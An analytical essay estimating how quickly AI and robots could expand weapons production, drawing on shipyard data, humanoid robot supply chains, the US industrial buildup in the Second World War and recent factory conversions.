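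HII's other large yard, Ingalls, had tried the same supplier's software first. The Maritime Executive's *Huntington Ingalls Tries Out AI to Fight Schedule Delays* reports that HII saw significant improvements in schedule performance and decided to use the software in all its yards. Output is a more important measure, though, because a yard can keep to its schedule better without building more. An HII executive quoted in DredgeWire's *Unmanned shipbuilding operations to get boost* said throughput rose 14 percent in 2025 and hoped it would rise another 15 percent in 2026.

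AI doesn't explain all of that. HII hired more than 6,000 shipbuilders in the first ten months of 2026, raised wages and sent more work to other yards, according to The Vanguard USA's *HII books $32.4 billion in new contracts in one quarter* (2026). Newport News also told Defense One that 17 parts from a single foundry were delaying its submarines. Better scheduling can't supply missing castings, so the yard worked with the Navy on printing the parts instead. The Navy is also investing in better management, and in December 2025 it announced $448 million for software to modernize yards and their suppliers, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025).

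The third factor, more manual workers, looks low for manufacturing. Factories employ about 13 million of roughly 160 million American workers. If AI took over office work and a tenth of the workers outside manufacturing moved into factory jobs, the factory workforce would more than double.

Whether output doubled too would depend on the machines. If labor makes up 60 percent of costs and σ is 0.5, twice as many workers with the same machinery produce only about 43 percent more. A plant that runs one shift can avoid this limit by adding a second. But the THAAD line is already at its maximum rate, so more workers would add little output until the line had more tools.

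Redoing Davidson and Hadshar's calculation with figures from today's AI gives about 3.7 times the output instead of ten. This uses 1.4 from the laboratory trial, 1.3 from HII (assuming AI caused all of its growth in 2025 and all the growth it hoped for in 2026) and 2 for extra workers. The estimate is very crude, since a higher chance of finishing a task is different from higher output per hour, and a superintelligence should do better than the AI of 2025. Still, 3.7 times the output would be enormous in a buildup. It would also require 3.7 times as many rocket motors, magnets and castings, unless designers found ways to use fewer.

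### Why robots stayed in car plants

Factories have used robots for more than half a century. A standard industrial arm repeats a programmed movement very accurately, which is ideal for spot-welding car bodies, painting them or loading a press. It works much less well when parts vary or arrive in slightly different positions. Binder explains that older arms could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost.

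That cost is the main reason weapons makers use fewer robots than carmakers do. Suppose programming an arm and building the fixtures to hold a part cost $50,000, and the robot saves $20 on each part. The setup pays for itself after 2,500 parts. A car plant can make that many in a few days, but a missile plant making 600 a year would need more than four years, and the design may have changed by then. If AI vision and planning cut the setup cost to $2,000, it would pay for itself after 100 parts, or two months.

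Some defense work is also physically difficult for robots. A ship's joints vary in shape and fit, and the welder may have to crawl to reach them. HII's robot welders still work alongside people, and Naval Today's *HII signs deal with Path Robotics on AI welding* (2026) reports that the company has no autonomous AI system for its specialized high-tolerance welds.

If AI removes the need for fixed programs, robot arms could matter sooner than humanoid robots. Factories already have more than four million robot arms. Manufacturers made about 570,000 more in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

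### What humanoid robots did in 2026

Humanoids can in principle use tools and workplaces designed for people, so a factory could adopt them without rebuilding everything. Their numbers are rising quickly from a very low base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipped, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

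Few of these robots do factory work. According to Counterpoint Research, 13 percent of shipments in the first half of the year, or about 2,900 robots, went to manufacturing and 5 percent went to warehouses. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 percent, probably because it counts robots that greet or perform for visitors as commercial. Theme parks, shops and reception desks drove most of the growth in the third quarter. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by IT Home said factory and warehouse deployments were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

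Manufacturers claim better results. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), the Chinese company AgiBot claims that its robots on a production line tell good products from faulty ones with a 100 percent success rate. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A robot that misjudges 1 percent of products could still get 299 in a row right.

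AgiBot reports that its first workstation took about four months to go live and that copies of it took one to two weeks. If these figures are right, a factory with hundreds of identical stations could bring in robots quickly. A weapons plant with many different jobs and few copies of each would face the four-month wait for each job, unless better AI shortened it.

AgiBot's forecasts should also be treated with some caution. In July the company expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 14,300 humanoids in the first nine months, so it would need to ship more than 25,000 in the last three to reach even the low end, unless its forecast includes other kinds of robot. Bank of America expected 90,000 humanoids from all manufacturers in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), while in August Counterpoint projected 50,000 or more.

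Sales are also a poor guide to how skilled the robots are. Denain and Rivière think most humanoids still can't do much useful work and that people buy them mainly for research or marketing. Data on how long the robots run before they fail and how often a person has to step in would be far better evidence than sales or demonstrations.

### From remote work to physical work

Binder argues that robots will become capable once AI does. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and predicting how objects move. An AI that could do every remote job would need these skills, as well as real-time control and the ability to learn as it worked. Binder thinks operating a machine takes the same skills, so such an AI could also run a robot.

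He supports this with examples of machines that people control remotely. Operators have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used remotely controlled machines to build structures under water and perform surgery. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld. So a crude hand can do skilled work if it is controlled well, and robots have lacked that control. Binder adds that robots could have tools mounted directly on their arms, instead of gripping drills made for human fingers.

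One objection is that skilled work depends on touch. A machinist can feel a burr that a camera misses, and an electrician can tell from the resistance whether a connector has seated. People who use a split-hook prosthesis can manage without feeling in the fingers, but they still feel forces through the arm and shoulder. Robots can have force sensors too. Denain and Rivière also point out that software has often made up for limited hardware, as when the company Physical Intelligence used simple grippers for very precise tasks.

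Training data may be harder to replace. Documents and videos on the internet contain almost no record of how much force a worker used. Davidson and Hadshar give the cost of collecting physical data as one reason to expect AI to automate manual work after office work. The shortage would ease as robots spread. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would collect 200,000 hours of experience daily, as much as 25 four-year apprenticeships, and could share all of it. However, if they spent those hours packing boxes, they wouldn't learn to weld titanium.

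Robots also wear out. Suppose a pair of robot hands costs $5,000 and lasts 1,000 hours. That adds only $5 an hour to the cost of running the robot, which is affordable if it replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. But a robot that runs 8,000 hours a year would use eight pairs, so a million robots would need eight million pairs a year, and making that many would be harder than paying for them.

Robots could replace skilled workers even if they were much slower. Binder's examples show that machines can do the jobs but not that they can do them quickly, because work through remote manipulators usually takes several times as long as work by hand. But a robot working at a quarter of human speed for 8,000 hours a year would do as much as one full-time employee. At that speed, Binder's $30,000 robot would pay for itself in about six months instead of six weeks. Only a few steps, such as pouring propellant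 before it sets, would have to be done at human speed.

Binder's argument about what a true AGI could eventually do is convincing, and none of these objections looks permanent. In the first year or two, though, robots would probably take over simpler jobs such as moving parts and loading machines, which would still free people for the skilled work.

### How many robots factories could build

Denain and Rivière ask how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that this happens at the end of 2027 and that ordinary people run the expansion. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 15 million a year plausible if suppliers expand very aggressively, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

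The reducer, a precise gearbox at a robot's joint, is the part most likely to run short. Electric motors spin fast with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a leg. The table shows how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply per year if no one else used that part.

| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers (hips and thighs) | 500,000 |
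| Cycloidal reducers (elbows) | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (wrists and fingers) | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | About 4,500,000 |

Factories make tens of billions of bearings a year, so bearings would not limit robot production. Better hands would worsen the reducer shortage because they would require more reducers. Tesla's Optimus robot has about 50 actuators (the motor units that move its joints) in each hand. If other companies copied this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

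Reducers need accurate machining but no clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold with enough demand. But suppliers have little reason to invest before that demand exists. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes a cycle in which low sales discourage investment in specialized production lines, which keeps costs high and sales low. The parts for one humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000. A government could end this cycle without superintelligence by promising to buy a million robots.

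Magnet supply would become a problem at the upper end of the range. Ten million humanoids would use about 12 percent of the present supply of heavy rare earths and 10 percent of the neodymium and praseodymium, according to Policy Gradients' *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*. The neodymium and praseodymium would amount to more than twice what MP Materials was refining in 2026.

To grow from 50,000 humanoids in 2026 to 5 million in 2030, output would have to double about every seven months. That is close to the pace in 2026, but sustaining it is much harder when each doubling adds millions of robots instead of thousands. Forecasts that assume no sudden jump in demand are far lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million.

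For a state with a two-year lead, the first year matters most, and much of it would be spent building factories. The present supply of reducers would allow at most 500,000 humanoids. Working 8,000 hours a year, they could do the work of two million people at human speed, but of only 500,000 at a quarter of that speed. China would also have much influence over who got them, since its manufacturers shipped more than 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. If it stopped exporting robots and reducers, an American superintelligence would at first have to rely mainly on people and on the robot arms already in American factories.

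## What limited production in the Second World War

The United States carried out the largest arms buildup in history during the Second World War without robots or AI, although it ran short of machines, materials and workers in turn. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, uses the wartime conversion of car factories as a guide to how fast a superintelligence could switch industry to weapons. The munitions figures below are estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the War Production Board (WPB), the agency that coordinated the buildup.

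| Year | Military aircraft | Merchant ships (million gross tons) | Munitions (billions of 1944 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,100 | 0.4 | 0.3 (average for 1935–39) |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 5.5 | 20 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 11.4 | 38 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 9.3 | 42 |

Aircraft output rose about 45-fold and munitions output about 140-fold, which hardly anyone expected. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) recounts that when President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. Factories built almost twice that number in 1944 alone. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of a slow buildup that rest on a list of bottlenecks.

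### Where the growth came from

Most of the extra munitions came from people and plants that had been idle or making something else. Between 1939 and 1944 the number of manufacturing workers rose by about 70 percent, and their average week rose from under 38 hours to just over 45. Total factory hours therefore doubled, while munitions output grew 140-fold. Between 1941 and 1944 munitions output rose more than ninefold with only 8 percent more steel output. Government purchases rose from 9 percent of GDP at the start of the war to 44 percent in 1945.

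US car makers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and went on to supply about a fifth of the country's war production by value, including trucks, tanks, guns and aircraft engines. Chrysler had started earlier, breaking ground on a tank plant near Detroit in September 1940. It finished its first tank the following April and eventually built more than 22,000.

In Ilzetzki's data, hours worked and factory floor space in aircraft production each grew about 2.5-fold from January 1942 to the wartime peak, while the number of aircraft produced grew 3.5-fold. More workers and plant explain roughly three-quarters of that growth in proportional terms, and a productivity gain of about 35 percent explains the rest. Measuring output by weight, to allow for the shift to big bombers, gives a productivity gain of about 250 percent, which accounts for at least half of the growth. The true productivity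 gain is probably between these two figures, because a bomber twice as heavy doesn't take twice as much work to build.

Longer hours helped most at the beginning. Workers in the median airframe plant put in nearly 50 hours a week in 1942 and about 45 from 1943. If full capacity means running day and night with as many workers on every shift as on the first, the plants reached 52 percent of capacity at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 percent before and after the war. Extra shifts could therefore have raised output from the same buildings by about half. Binder's emergency case, in which plants stop only for maintenance, goes well beyond what American aircraft makers did even at the end of 1942. Robots might make it possible, but we can't confirm that from the wartime record.

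Foreign orders started the buildup early. French and British contracts paid for extensions to American aircraft and engine plants before Congress had voted large sums for its own forces. British shipbuilders arrived in September 1940 with plans and authority to order sixty freighters, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*, and that order helped create new yards in California and Maine. By 1941, before the United States had fought a battle, annual aircraft output was nine times its 1939 level.

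### A bomber an hour

In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, visited the California factory that made the B-24, a four-engine bomber. By his own account, which Strategos' *Willow Run* reproduces, he spent one night working out how to build the plane on an assembly line. By morning he had sketched a mile-long factory on hotel notepaper and was sure it could produce a bomber an hour.

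| Step at Willow Run | Date | Months after groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Groundbreaking | 18 April 1941 | 0 |
| First parts | September 1941 | 5 |
| First complete bomber | 10 September 1942 | 17 |
| 1,000th bomber | November 1943 | 31 |
| One bomber an hour | Mid-1944 | About 39 |

The groundbreaking date comes from the Ann Arbor District Library, and the date of the first parts comes from *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* gives only 14 months to the first bomber, probably because workers assembled the earliest planes with parts from elsewhere. Either way, constructing the building caused little of the delay.

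Tooling took much longer. Engineers spent four months on drawings, producing five miles of blueprints a day. Another 900 people worked day and night, seven days a week, to design the tools. A B-24 had 1,225,000 parts, and stamping them took more than 30,000 dies, as many as a carmaker would need for eight or nine model changes. Toolmakers then had to cut those dies from steel.

The Army also kept changing the plane's design. It issued eight sets of changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and later changes sometimes stopped production. A car maker's steel dies are cheap per part if the design stays fixed for a year, but expensive if it changes sooner. The military eventually agreed to buy standard aircraft and send them to separate modification centers for the latest equipment, so that the assembly line could keep moving.

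The next problem was a shortage of workers. The plant stood in farmland some 30 miles from Detroit, tires and gasoline were scarce, and nearby towns had few rooms to rent. Federal officials planned 6,000 homes for workers in May 1942, cut the number to 2,500 in August and then settled for temporary housing. Also in August, police evicted workers who were camping near the plant. Michigan Tech attributes much of the shortfall in output to the labor shortage.

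The Henry Ford's *Interior of the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant during Construction, 1941* gives a rate of 650 bombers a month by the end of 1944, or nearly one an hour around the clock. The plant's total of 8,685 bombers works out at a much lower average, about 260 a month from the first complete plane to the end of production in June 1945.

William Knudsen, the General Motors president who went to Washington to run war production, had expected delays like these. According to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, he thought it would take 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. Willow Run took 17 months for the first stage and about 22 more for the second.

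### Building Liberty ships

American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, which were plain cargo ships. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel-laying to delivery in 1941. By 1943 the average build time was about six weeks. Labor per ship fell less sharply, from more than a million hours for the earliest ships to around half a million by the end of 1943.

Build time fell so much further than labor because the yards moved work off the slipway, the ramp where workers assemble a hull. Crews welded large sections nearby and cranes lifted them into place, so a large part of a ship was already built when its keel was laid. The *Robert E. Peary* set the record in November 1942, going from keel to launch in under five days, but this was a publicity stunt for which the yard had prepared sections in advance.

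Design also helped increase production. Warships had priority at the factories that could cut gears for steam turbines, so the Liberty ship used an older type of piston steam engine that many ordinary machine works could build. This limited the ship to about 11 knots but avoided delays in waiting for turbine gears. Welding also let the yards divide shipbuilding into simple jobs that newcomers could learn in weeks.

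Economists long treated the Liberty yards as a standard example of learning by doing, in which workers and managers improve through practice. The ships were nearly identical, and the yards kept building them faster. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records of investment in the yards from the National Archives and found that including them changed the estimated rate of learning. Many yards had started building ships before they had all their cranes and workshops, so some of the improvement attributed to practice came from added equipment. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, interpreted his results as showing that capital explains most of the gain in labor productivity.

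Thompson also found that some of the yards' speed came from lower quality. Hundreds of welded ships developed cracks during the war, and a few broke in two. The steel turned brittle in cold water, and a crack that might have stopped at the edge of a riveted plate could continue across a welded hull. Nobody had tested enough large welded ships in winter seas to know this beforehand.

The yards seem to have kept what they did learn. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson estimates that they lost much less of their skill over time than earlier studies had found, and perhaps none.

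### Practice, pressure and the cost of switching

The same doubt hangs over every learning curve. In peacetime, cheaper products sell better, so falling costs cause production to grow as well as the other way round. Output also tends to grow steadily, so experience and time increase together and nobody can separate their effects. Lafond and colleagues saw the war as a natural experiment, because battlefield needs pushed orders up and later down with little regard for cost. They fitted this formula:

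c = c₀ · Z^(−b) · e^(−a·t)

Here c is the cost of one unit, c₀ is a constant, Z is the number of units made so far and t is time. The exponent b measures how much costs fall with experience, and a is the rate at which costs would fall without it, for instance through better machines or ideas from other industries.

| Data | What it measures | Fall with each doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to time |
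|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labor hours per unit | 14% | 33% |
| 523 military products | Cost per unit, early and late in the war | 4% | 60% |
| War Department contracts | Price indices | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time mattered about equally. Labor hours fell 6.6 percent a month, while unit costs and contract prices fell only 0.8 percent. The labor data come mostly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast, and new machinery can save labor without saving much money. Wartime labor hours are therefore the most favorable measure of how quickly production can improve.

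Lafond and colleagues can't tell where either effect came from. One of their examples, a Ford armored car, kept getting cheaper to build after monthly output dropped, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered. But they also cite a study that found productivity at Boeing's Seattle bomber plant stopped growing when production slowed.

Ilzetzki noticed that the aircraft production lines with the most output by May 1945 had already been more productive 16 months earlier, so the military may have given more orders to the more productive plants. To get around this, he predicted demand for each line from the combined output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants in the country. The military based the number of bombers or fighters it wanted on strategy, not on what any single factory could do. His data cover 61 plants and 83 models.

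A 1 percent increase in demand raised a line's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. Productivity grew 60 to 100 percent more in the plants that were already busiest than in the others. Busy plants subcontracted about 10 percent of their hours within six months of a rise in orders, and they kept absenteeism from rising as much as it did elsewhere. They may also have been quicker to adopt assembly-line methods, but the evidence is only suggestive.

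This supports the case for a fast buildup. Managers of factories running at full capacity found ways to raise productivity, and a superintelligence should find more ways, sooner. But if the same relation between demand and productivity held for large increases, a tenfold rise in demand would raise productivity only about 2.2-fold, and the plant would still need 4.6 times the workers and floor space.

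Manufacturing as a whole may have become less productive. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that output per unit of labor and capital fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, or about 11 percent in total. Productivity was still lower in 1948, after industry had returned to civilian work, than in 1941. It fell partly because factories had to make things they had never made before. Shortages and hoarding of materials, components and labor also repeatedly idled plants (Field, quoted in Bunk).

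Field's result and the other two can all be right, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose a stove factory that produces $10 of goods per hour of work switches to aircraft parts, producing $5 per hour at first and $8 with practice. Its productivity in aircraft parts has risen by 60 percent, but it is still 20 percent less productive than when it made stoves. Prices in a war economy are hard to interpret, so Field relies most on the comparison between two peacetime years. In *The Economic Consequences of US Mobilization for the Second World War*, his reply to a symposium on his book, he concedes that the economist Robert Gordon remains a skeptic.

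### Machine tools, then metals, then workers

The first general shortage was of machine tools, the lathes, milling machines and grinders that cut metal to shape. Every arms plant needed them, and so did the firms that made them. Annual shipments rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, helped by early French and British orders. In March 1942 the War Production Board issued criteria for choosing suppliers that, unlike those of 1940, left out price. Procurement officers were to put speed of delivery first, then save the best-equipped plants for the hardest items and favor firms that needed the fewest new machines.

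By the second half of 1942 the tools were arriving, and the new plants needed more metal than the country could supply. Supplies of the three main metals responded very differently. Steelmakers were already running close to capacity in 1941 and added little. Aluminum output grew more than fivefold between 1939 and 1943, partly because smelters could use electricity from the huge dams the government had built in the Northwest during the Depression. Copper was so short that the Treasury lent the atomic bomb project more than 14,000 tons of silver to wind its electromagnets, and ammunition makers tried steel cartridge cases in place of brass.

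Rubber was a special case because the United States grew almost none. By April 1942 Japan had cut off nearly all natural rubber, a danger that experts had widely foreseen, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and American output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. The country rationed tires in the meantime. Since the warning and the method were already available, more intelligence would have helped only if the government had acted on it by 1940.

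Labor became the main shortage during 1943. The armed forces had taken millions of men, and unemployment fell to about 1 percent in 1944. Women filled more than a third of the jobs in aircraft plants by late 1943. Boeing couldn't find enough people to build bombers in Seattle, and in September 1943 the government began to limit new contracts in crowded West Coast cities. Each shortage had become serious only after factories had dealt with the one before it, as one would expect if the scarcest input limits output.

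### The Controlled Materials Plan

At first the government dealt with shortages by assigning priority ratings to orders. Officers gave their own orders the highest rating they could, and soon there wasn't enough metal to fill all the top-rated orders. A factory might get its steel but wait months for its copper.

A shortage reduces output further when factories get some of the materials they need but not others. Suppose there is enough steel, copper and aluminum for two-thirds of all orders, every product needs all three, and a factory's chance of getting one metal is independent of whether it gets the others. The chance of getting all three is (2/3)³, so only about 30 of every 100 factories can finish their products. Giving full sets to 67 factories instead would more than double output with the same amount of metal. The actual loss was smaller because real factories could wait or trade.

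The Controlled Materials Plan, which the WPB announced in November 1942 and had in full operation by July 1943, was a way of handing out full sets:

1. Contractors reported how much of each metal they needed for their products, and in which months.
2. The Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and other agencies added up these figures for their own programs.
3. The WPB compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a share for the quarter.
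4. The agencies cut their programs to fit and divided the metal among their main contractors, who passed some of it on to subcontractors.
5. Mills filled orders that carried an allotment number.

The fourth step was the difficult one because it forced agencies to give up projects before they had wasted metal on them. The military had already had to accept one such cut in late 1942, when Nathan, Kuznets and their colleagues showed that its plans for 1943 were impossible and the Joint Chiefs reduced them from about $93 billion to $80 billion. The economists were much more accurate than they had been in 1940.

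Munitions output nearly doubled in 1943, while steel output rose about 3 percent. Not all of the increase in munitions was due to the plan for allocating materials, since many new factories opened in the same months. But matching millions of orders to a limited supply is cognitive work, and a superintelligence could have done it in 1940 with far better information than clerks with punched cards had in 1943, provided contractors reported honestly.

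### Germany and the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union shows how much organization can get out of limited resources. In 1942 it made about 8 million tons of steel to Germany's 30 million, yet it built around 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 6,000, and 25,000 aircraft to Germany's 15,000. Soviet factories made a few simple designs in long runs and avoided changing them. The government also cut civilian consumption to the edge of starvation, and in 1941 it had moved some 1,500 factories east, out of the German army's reach. Organization explains only part of the Soviet advantage, because Germany was also building submarines, and the Allies were sending trucks, aluminum and explosives that Soviet industry didn't have to make.

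Germany's munitions output nearly tripled between 1941 and 1944, from about $6 billion to $17 billion in Goldsmith's prices. Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942, took credit for rationalizing production, but historians such as Adam Tooze argue that much of the increase came from plants begun before he took over and from giving arms makers more steel and labor. In its best year, Germany produced well under half the munitions that the United States made in 1944.

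### How much more intelligence would have helped

If American aircraft makers had known in January 1942 everything they would know at the wartime peak, they could have built about 35 percent more aircraft by number, or 3.5 times as much by weight, with the same workers and floor space, according to Ilzetzki's figures. These estimates overstate what knowledge alone could do, because some of the productivity gain required new equipment. To increase output further, manufacturers had to wait for more buildings, tools and people.

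Better management could have increased production. Lafond and colleagues report an old finding that rates of improvement differed more between shipyards than between types of ship within a yard, which suggests that some yards were better run. If a superintelligence had brought every yard up to the standard of the best, the country would have had more ships in 1942. It would also have prevented some of the problems at Willow Run. Ford's engineers reduced one landing-gear part to three large castings, and a better designer could have simplified the whole plane before anyone cut a die. However, some of the Army's design changes came from combat experience that no designer had in 1940.

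The evidence that production lagged investment is harder to dispute. Ilzetzki finds that investment in aircraft plants took about nine months to become usable floor space. Across industry, construction of war plants peaked in 1942 and munitions output peaked in late 1943. The steelworks, dams and foreign-financed engine plants were older still, and nearly every aircraft that American forces used in large numbers was at least being designed before Pearl Harbor. So output in 1943 and 1944 mostly reflected investment made one to three years earlier. A state that acquired superintelligence in 1942 would probably have gained most in the first year from planning like the Controlled Materials Plan.

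Modern weapons would make a similar buildup harder because they may need parts, such as radar modules or single-crystal turbine blades, that only one or two companies can make. The B-24 was mostly aluminum sheet that a car maker's presses could shape. The number of parts is not the obstacle, since an F-35 fighter has about 300,000, a quarter of the figure for the B-24, although the B-24 figure probably includes rivets.

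Tight tolerances were a problem for car makers even during the Second World War. When Ford's British company agreed to build the Merlin aircraft engine, it found the tolerances on Rolls-Royce's drawings too loose for mass production, because Rolls-Royce's fitters adjusted parts by hand. Ford spent about a year redrawing them. A missile seeker needs calibration as well as accurate parts, and car plants have nothing equivalent to the test chambers used for that work.

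Supply chains have changed most since the war. In 1942, American mines, mills and smelters could supply most of what a bomber or a freighter needed, though rubber was an exception. A modern missile needs magnets and gallium from China and propellant ingredients from a handful of approved plants. The closest modern equivalent to wartime mass production is probably the manufacture of cheap drones or cruise missiles, which ordinary workshops could assemble if they had the motors and chips.

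## Converting civilian factories to weapons production

A superintelligence that took over existing car plants wouldn't have to wait for new ones to be built. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with two possible endings, relies on this kind of conversion. In the "slowdown" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain starts buying car plants in February 2028, when its AI already outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so a tenth of its plants might make 100,000 robots a month. The scenario projects a million robots a month in mid-2028, including vehicles and assembly-line machines as well as humanoids. In the "race" ending, production reaches a million robots a month at the end of 2028, after America and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the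 normal rules don't apply.

The historical model is the wartime conversion of American car plants. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligence would make conversion about five times faster, which they call a reasonable but very uncertain guess. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander points to Willow Run, which was making a bomber an hour three years after the government asked Ford for a plant. He suggests a superintelligence might do the same in one year, though he says he is skeptical. Willow Run is an odd example of conversion, because Ford built it new on farmland.

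Assuming one robot for every car is cautious by weight, since a car weighs more than 20 times as much as a humanoid, but much less cautious when it comes to parts. The world's present output of reducers for robot joints would supply about 42,000 humanoids a month. The first 100,000 robots would need more than twice that monthly output if they were all humanoids of today's design, and car assembly plants don't make reducers. A superintelligence might design robots that need fewer reducers, but it would have to test the new joints.

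### What an existing plant saves

Conversion saves the time it takes to get land, permits, a building and a power connection. At Tesla's Shanghai car plant, a suitable empty building would have saved more than half of the first year. An existing plant also comes with workers who live nearby, suppliers under contract, and cranes, presses and machine tools that can be used for more than one product.

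The factory's new owner still needs dies, fixtures and test equipment for the weapon. Staff may need security clearances, and the military has to qualify the parts. Explosives and propellants are the hardest to add. Safety rules keep explosives away from homes and other workplaces, so a car plant in a city can make empty shell bodies but usually can't fill them.

A modern car line may be harder to convert than one from 1941. At that time Ford made much of each car itself, and its workshops had many lathes and milling machines that skilled workers could set up to make other parts. Suppliers now make most of a car by value, so an assembly plant has equipment for welding, painting and final assembly but few machines that could cut a missile part. The plant's welding robots are set up in cells for one family of car bodies, and the plant keeps only hours or days of parts in stock.

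Computer-controlled machine tools can switch to some new parts by loading a different program, which a superintelligence could write in minutes. People still do most of the work in car plants. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, estimated that robots could so far do perhaps 10 percent of the company's operations, according to Fortune (2025). An AI could give those workers new instructions much faster than engineers could rebuild a line of welding robots.

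Retooling can take a long time even when the new product is another vehicle. Gulf News' *Ford reopens $3.5 billion Canada plant despite Trump's US manufacturing push* reports that Ford stopped production at its plant in Oakville, Ontario, for two years to prepare it for a pickup truck the company already made elsewhere. Some of the delay came from Ford's decision in 2024 to drop its original plan to build electric SUVs there. A superintelligence might have avoided that change of plan, but it would still have had to replace the tooling.

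### Ventilators in 2020

Car makers' best-known recent conversion was to ventilators. In March 2020, General Motors partnered with Ventec, a small company that had been making at most a few hundred ventilators a month. Using a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, they shipped their first ventilators about four weeks later and had made 30,000 by early September. Ford and GE Healthcare made 50,000 of a simpler model over roughly the same period, under license from a Florida company that had been making about three a day.

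GM and Ford's ventilator production in 2020 is good evidence that a large manufacturer can multiply the output of a small one within months. The two companies contributed buildings, workers and purchasing departments that could find hundreds of parts quickly. They didn't turn car assembly lines into ventilator lines, and they started from existing designs. The US drug regulator also relaxed its approval rules for ventilators that March, which removed much of the usual qualification time.

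British manufacturers had a similar experience. A group that included Airbus, Ford and several Formula One teams made 13,437 ventilators in about 12 weeks, using designs from two established medical companies. The vacuum-cleaner company Dyson designed a new ventilator, but no hospital used it.

Most of the ventilators built by American car makers arrived after the first wave of patients had peaked in April. A missile would be even harder to make, because it contains explosives and has to work without adjustment after years in storage, whereas doctors can watch a ventilator and change its settings.

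### Germany, Russia and Ukraine

German companies have started converting civilian plants to weapons production, but slowly. In February 2025 the tank maker KNDS agreed to take over Alstom's railway plant in Görlitz, where workers had built trains for about 175 years. KNDS planned to make parts for Leopard 2 tanks and other armored vehicles there and to keep roughly 350 to 400 of the plant's 700 workers. The plant is better suited to this work than it might seem, because railway cars and tanks both require workers who can weld large steel structures.

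Rheinmetall, which makes both arms and car parts, announced in early 2025 that it would bring defense work to its car-parts plants in Berlin and Neuss. The Berlin plant would make metal parts for ammunition but would not handle explosives. Rheinmetall has also offered jobs at its Unterlüß ammunition plant to workers from a nearby Continental car-parts plant that is closing. Moving the workers can be easier than moving explosives production into their old factory.

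Russia has converted civilian sites faster, mainly for drones. In 2023, state television showed workers making Lancet attack drones in a former shopping mall in Izhevsk. Another drone factory is in the Alabuga special economic zone, which the government had developed for civilian industry. Workers there first assembled kits from Iran, then gradually made more of each drone themselves. Leaked plans called for 6,000 Shahed-type drones by September 2025. By the middle of that year, Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 2,700 a month.

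Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024, many of them in small workshops that assembled cheap civilian parts. A state at war can therefore expand drone production enormously without the superintelligence imagined in AI 2027. But assembly depends heavily on suppliers, and both Ukraine and Russia have relied on large numbers of Chinese motors, engines and electronics.

### Patriot parts from General Motors

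In the United States, GM's defense division delivered its first housing parts for the PAC-3 MSE interceptor on 28 August 2026, 22 days after signing a contract, according to Military Times' *Lockheed Martin gets first batch of Patriot interceptor parts from General Motors* (2026). Such parts traditionally take months or years. Lockheed Martin confirms the dates and adds that GM used its casting and machining equipment.

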